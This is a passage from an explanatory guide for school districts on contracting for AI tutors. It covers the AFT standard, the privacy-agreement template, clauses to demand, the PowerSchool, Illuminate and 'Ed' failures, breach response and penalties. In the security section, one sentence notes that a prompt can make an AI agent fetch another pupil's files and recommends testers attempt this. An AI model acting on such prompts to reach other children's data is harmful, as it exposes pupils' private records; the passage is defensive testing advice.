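The New York City and Los Angeles school districts both plan extensive audits of their technology contracts and AI tools, focusing on privacy, transparency and accountability, ABC News reports. New York's existing check covers only privacy and security. The district wants to add bias, fairness and whether a tool helps pupils learn, and an advisory coalition will make recommendations in April 2027, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. A good contract can settle the privacy questions, but it can't show whether a tool helps pupils learn. Los Angeles is reviewing how teachers use AI in lessons and what safeguards it needs, and a committee will report by the end of the school year, according to K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026).

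### How the AFT standard works as a contract

The AFT standard is an agreement between an AI company and the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body that the union launched in 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026, and the union announced on 9 November that Anthropic had signed too (AFT, 2026). The commitments last two years unless both sides renew them, and a company can leave with 60 days' notice.

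A district is not a party to this agreement, so it has to write the protections into its own contract with the company. The district can then enforce them itself, and they still apply if the company later leaves the standard or the union expels it. Districts can add the terms to a current Microsoft contract without renewing or renegotiating it, according to K-12 Dive.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district did anything (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*). But under the signed text, published by the National Academy for AI Instruction, a district can enforce the protections only once they are in its agreement. In court, a signed amendment would help a district much more than a public promise might.

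The standard covers only products made mainly for education, so it excludes general software for office work, search, cloud computing and development, even if schools use it. A covered product must also be one that pupils or staff log in to under an agreement with the company. The example tutor runs on another company's model. Even if that model provider has signed, the access it sells to developers is probably not an educational product under the definition, and the district is not its customer. The district therefore has to get the platform provider to accept the terms and impose them on the model provider.

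Signatories must hold or be pursuing several outside certifications. These include SOC 2 Type II (an auditor's report on whether security controls worked over a period) and international standards for managing security (ISO 27001), privacy (ISO 27701) and AI (ISO 42001). None of them covers how an AI agent responds to a frightened child. Microsoft does not yet have ISO 42001 certification for its education products and aims to get it by 31 December 2027, nearly 16 months into a 24-month term. Several of the certificates it lists are for Microsoft 365, so a district should check that each one covers the product its pupils use.

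The remedies are slower than the union's word "iron-clad" suggests. The standard gives a company a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before the other side can act on it. The standard sets no number of days for this period, only that it be "reasonable under the circumstances", and the union cannot expel a company solely for an unfinished repair that the company is diligently pursuing. The union or a district can still ask a court for an immediate order to stop serious harm. A district can also end its contract over a serious violation that the company fails to fix, and seek whatever damages the contract allows. The standard does not raise a contract's cap on damages, even if the cap is low.

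The rule on breach notices is better. The company must notify the district within 72 hours of becoming aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, even if it is still investigating, and then send updates. However, two clauses conflict on how long this duty lasts after the contract ends. One continues it for as long as the company or a subcontractor holds the data, while the other ends it after two years at the latest. A district should copy the first clause into its own agreement.

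### Critics, supporters and the companies that have not signed

Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's online safety group, told the Associated Press that the protections are meaningful but will work only if all the big companies sign. He also worries that schools will treat good privacy terms as a reason to use a product, although the agreement does not address whether AI belongs in classrooms or at what age. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union made the deal with a company that funds the union's academy. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) raises doubts about whether the de-identified usage data that Microsoft may still use is really anonymous.

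The union's president, Randi Weingarten, replies that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list", and that the union had to act because governments had not. Michael Mulgrew, who leads its New York City affiliate, says the standard gives districts leverage they lacked. Both also support the pauses and don't treat the standard as permission to use AI with young children, which partly answers Golin.

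The funding is a conflict of interest, but anyone can read the text and judge its terms. Most of the terms are stronger than what a small district could negotiate alone. The loose cure period and the narrow definition of a product are the parts to distrust, because they favour the company.

The largest gap is Google, the dominant supplier of technology to American schools. Weingarten said she had contacted the company before the announcement, and Google did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether it would offer similar protections. OpenAI said in September that it was discussing an agreement. A district that uses either company's products can still ask for the same terms, because the text is public.

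The district also has legal work of its own after a contract is signed. Anthropic promised in July to align its product for teachers with the union's guidelines and FERPA. In August it clarified that teachers who upload pupils' work without their district's approval might still break FERPA, Sparks reports.

### The agreements districts already use

Many American districts already use the National Data Privacy Agreement, a template from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of schools, states and companies. Its best feature is a page called the general offer of terms. Once a provider has signed that page for one district, other districts in the same state can get the same terms by signing it too, without lawyers. The table compares the template's first version, from 2020, with the AFT standard. A district should check which version it has signed.

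| Subject | National Data Privacy Agreement, 2020 | AFT standard |
|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | The provider may use it to develop educational products | No model training; limited use for product improvements |
| Deletion on request | Within 60 days | Up to 180 days |
| Breach notice | Within 72 hours of confirming a breach | Within 72 hours of confirming or reasonably suspecting one |
| Checks | The district may audit once a year and after a breach | Outside certificates, with reports to the Academy |
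| Memory, companion features, actions | No specific rules | Specific rules for each |

The older template is stronger on deletion and audits, while the AFT standard is stronger on everything specific to AI. The example district should use the template as its base, attach the AFT terms, and add a sentence saying that the stricter rule applies wherever the two differ.

Under California's Education Code, a contract that lacks the required terms on pupil records becomes void if the party at fault does not fix it after receiving notice and a reasonable opportunity to do so. A district that finds an old contract without those terms therefore has a strong reason to amend it.

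### Clauses to refuse and clauses to ask for

| Subject | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "These terms apply to our education products." | "These terms apply to the tutor, its model provider, all subcontractors and any feature added later." |
| Training | "We may use de-identified data to improve our services." | "Nobody may train or test a model on pupils' data, with or without names, except a safety filter the district has approved." |
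| Subcontractors | "We may share data with trusted partners." | "The provider lists each subcontractor, gives 30 days' notice of a new one and is liable for them all. The district may object and leave without a fee." |
| Security | "We take commercially reasonable measures." | "All staff and contractors log in with a second factor. The provider removes a leaver's access within 24 hours." |
| Breach notice | "We will notify you promptly after confirming a breach." | "The provider telephones the district within 24 hours of suspecting a breach and sends written notice within 72." |
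| Breach costs | "Our liability is limited to fees paid in the past 12 months." | "The provider pays for the investigation, notices and identity protection, up to a separate limit backed by insurance." |
| Repairs | "We will have a reasonable time to cure." | "The provider has 30 days. The district may suspend the tutor at once if pupils are at risk." |
| Changes | "We may update these terms at any time." | "No change to these terms or to the model takes effect without the district's written approval." |
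| Crisis alerts | "We may notify the school of concerning content." | "A trained person reads urgent alerts within 15 minutes and telephones the district's named contact." |
| Closure or sale | "We may transfer data as a business asset." | "If the provider closes or is sold, it returns the data within 30 days in a common format, then deletes it." |

Districts can easily overlook a contract's cap on what the provider must pay after a breach. Suppose a district with 10,000 pupils pays $5 a pupil, or $50,000 a year, and a breach costs $20 a pupil, or $200,000, to investigate and put right. If the cap equals a year's fees, taxpayers pay the other $150,000. A small provider may be unable to pay more even if the contract requires it, so the district should ask for proof of insurance.

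A provider may refuse some of these terms, especially if the district has only 10,000 pupils. The district should hold out longest for the terms on training, breach notice and crisis alerts, because the harm from conceding those is the hardest to undo. It can gain leverage by negotiating jointly with neighbouring districts.

### PowerSchool, Illuminate and "Ed"

PowerSchool sells the software in which many North American schools keep grades, addresses and medical notes. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen password to enter its customer support portal, which did not require a second factor such as a code from a phone. A maintenance tool there could export records from schools' databases. Federal prosecutors said the breach affected more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. A 19-year-old college student later pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence.

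PowerSchool knew of the theft by 28 December but didn't tell districts until 7 January. A 72-hour notice requirement would have set a deadline of 31 December. The company paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete the data, but several districts received new extortion demands in May 2025. Two-factor authentication would probably have stopped the intruder, who had only a password. Deleting old records sooner would have protected many former pupils, since some districts' stolen records went back decades.

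Illuminate Education, which sold software for tracking students' progress, lost data on 10.1 million students in a breach that began in December 2021. According to the FTC, the intruder used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The FTC also alleged that an outside firm had warned Illuminate in January 2020 of security weaknesses, that the company stored student data unencrypted, and that it waited almost two years to tell some school districts about the breach.

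The Illuminate breach affected about 820,000 current and former pupils in New York City. The city said the company had assured it that the data was encrypted, so another promise in the contract would have changed little. The city needed evidence, such as an outside tester's report or a list of active accounts that it could check against the company's staff list.

Los Angeles's chatbot, "Ed", failed for a different reason. Its supplier, a small company called AllHere, put most of its staff on leave in June 2024, and the school district then took the chatbot offline. The district had launched Ed that March to guide pupils through their schoolwork, starting with roughly 55,000 pupils in about 100 schools. It had agreed to pay AllHere up to $6 million and had paid about half by June. Prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors.

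There is no known breach of Ed's data. But a former AllHere executive told the news site The 74 that the chatbot included pupils' personal information in prompts that did not need it, shared it with other companies and processed some of it overseas, against the district's rules. The district could have tested this before launch by inspecting the complete prompts for a test account. Paying in stages for features that worked, checking the company's finances and adding a contract clause in case it closed would have limited the rest of the damage.

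### The security measures that matter most

Attackers got into both PowerSchool and Illuminate with stolen or forgotten logins, so access controls should come before more advanced security measures. Every employee, contractor and support tool that can reach pupils' data needs a second authentication factor. The AFT standard requires this for company staff. It also gives the company 24 hours to remove a leaver's access; at Illuminate, a former employee's login still worked more than three years after they left.

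The next priority is to limit how much data one account can take. The example tutor's database holds up to 18 million messages. If a support engineer can open at most 500 a day, a thief with that engineer's password would need almost 100 years to copy them all. The few accounts that can export in bulk should need a second person's approval to do so, and each bulk export should set off an alarm.

The AFT standard requires strong encryption for stored data and bars a company from keeping the keys beside the data they protect. This prevents someone who steals a disk or a backup from reading the data. Encryption is necessary, but it doesn't stop an intruder with a valid login, because the system decrypts the data for that login as it would for an employee.

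An AI agent requires some additional security checks. The platform's API key for the model must stay on the server, because anyone who finds it in a pupil's browser can use the platform's account. The code that fetches memory notes and essays must check which pupil is logged in, since a prompt can cause the model to request another child's files. Outside testers should try to find the key in the browser and to retrieve another pupil's files through the agent.

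The standard requires such a test every year, and recommends two for systems that serve children under 13. Companies get 30 days to fix critical and high-risk faults. That is too long for a fault that lets strangers read children's chats, so the district should be able to have the affected feature switched off until the company has fixed the fault. Since the 2025 amendments, COPPA also requires a provider to have a written security programme, with a named person in charge and a risk assessment at least once a year. A district can ask to see the latest assessment.

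### The first 72 hours after a breach

Suppose that at 4 p.m. on a Friday an alarm shows that a stolen support login has copied 40,000 of the tutor's chats.

**By 8 p.m. on Friday**, the provider disables the login, cancels open sessions and replaces any keys the intruder could have seen. Before anyone repairs the affected machines, it saves a copy of them. It also saves the access logs and pauses their automatic deletion. It then calls the district's named contact. If the district turns the tutor off, the page that replaces it should still show the button for 988.

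**By Saturday evening**, the provider sends written notice of what it knows and doesn't know, and the district calls its lawyer, its insurer and the police or the FBI. Nobody should rely on a thief's promise to delete the data. PowerSchool paid a ransom for such a promise, and some of its customers later received extortion demands involving the same data.

**By Sunday evening**, staff work out whose chats the intruder copied, looking first for crisis conversations, reports of abuse and the addresses of families in hiding. The pupils affected by these disclosures need a private call from a counsellor before any general letter goes out. The letter should name the type of data but leave out the content, in case an abusive parent opens it.

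**By 4 p.m. on Monday**, the district writes to families in plain language and in the languages they speak at home. The letter explains what happened, which data the intruder took, what the district has done and whom to call. If the data included Social Security numbers, the letter should also explain that parents can freeze a young child's credit file for free, which stops most attempts to borrow money in the child's name.

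In California, a company that holds data for someone else must tell the data's owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, companies there have had up to 30 days to notify the people affected. New York gives a school's contractor seven days to tell the school. California's breach law covers only listed kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers, passwords and medical details. A pupil's chat about a fight at home may not be covered, so the contract should define a breach as unauthorised access to any pupil data.

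The district should rehearse all this once a year, on a Friday afternoon, with the real telephone numbers.

### Penalties, and who can sue

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of COPPA, a maximum it set in January 2025. If a court counted each of the district's 4,000 younger pupils as one violation, the total could reach about $212 million. Real settlements are far smaller. Disney, for example, settled for $10 million. State attorneys general can also sue under COPPA, but parents cannot. In California, parents may be able to sue over the same conduct under state law.

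Both the company that collects the data and the outside companies it shares it with can be liable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids’ Privacy Update* (2026). Privacy professionals told the outlet they expect the FTC to look first at privacy policies, because it can find faults there without a deeper investigation.

Public prosecutors normally seek civil penalties like the $5,000 per child under Adam's Law, so a family may not receive the money. As passed in 2025, SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Families can also bring ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product, as Adam Raine's parents have. In New York, the attorney general enforces S9051B, which carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Under the state's student-privacy law, officials can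 also bar a contractor that misuses pupils' data from receiving more of it for up to five years, which could cost the contractor more than a fine.

States have recently pursued companies over breaches, but the payments have been small. Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025, and Illuminate agreed in November 2025 to pay California, Connecticut and New York a total of $5.1 million. The FTC's order against Illuminate required better security and deletion but no payment, because the agency used its general consumer protection powers, which usually don't allow fines for a first offence. New York's share of the settlement was $1.7 million for about 1.7 million pupils, or about a dollar each. At that rate, exposing the data of all 10,000 pupils in the example district would cost a provider $10,000, which is less than many outside security tests cost. The clause on breach costs may well give the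 provider a stronger reason to protect the data than a fine would.
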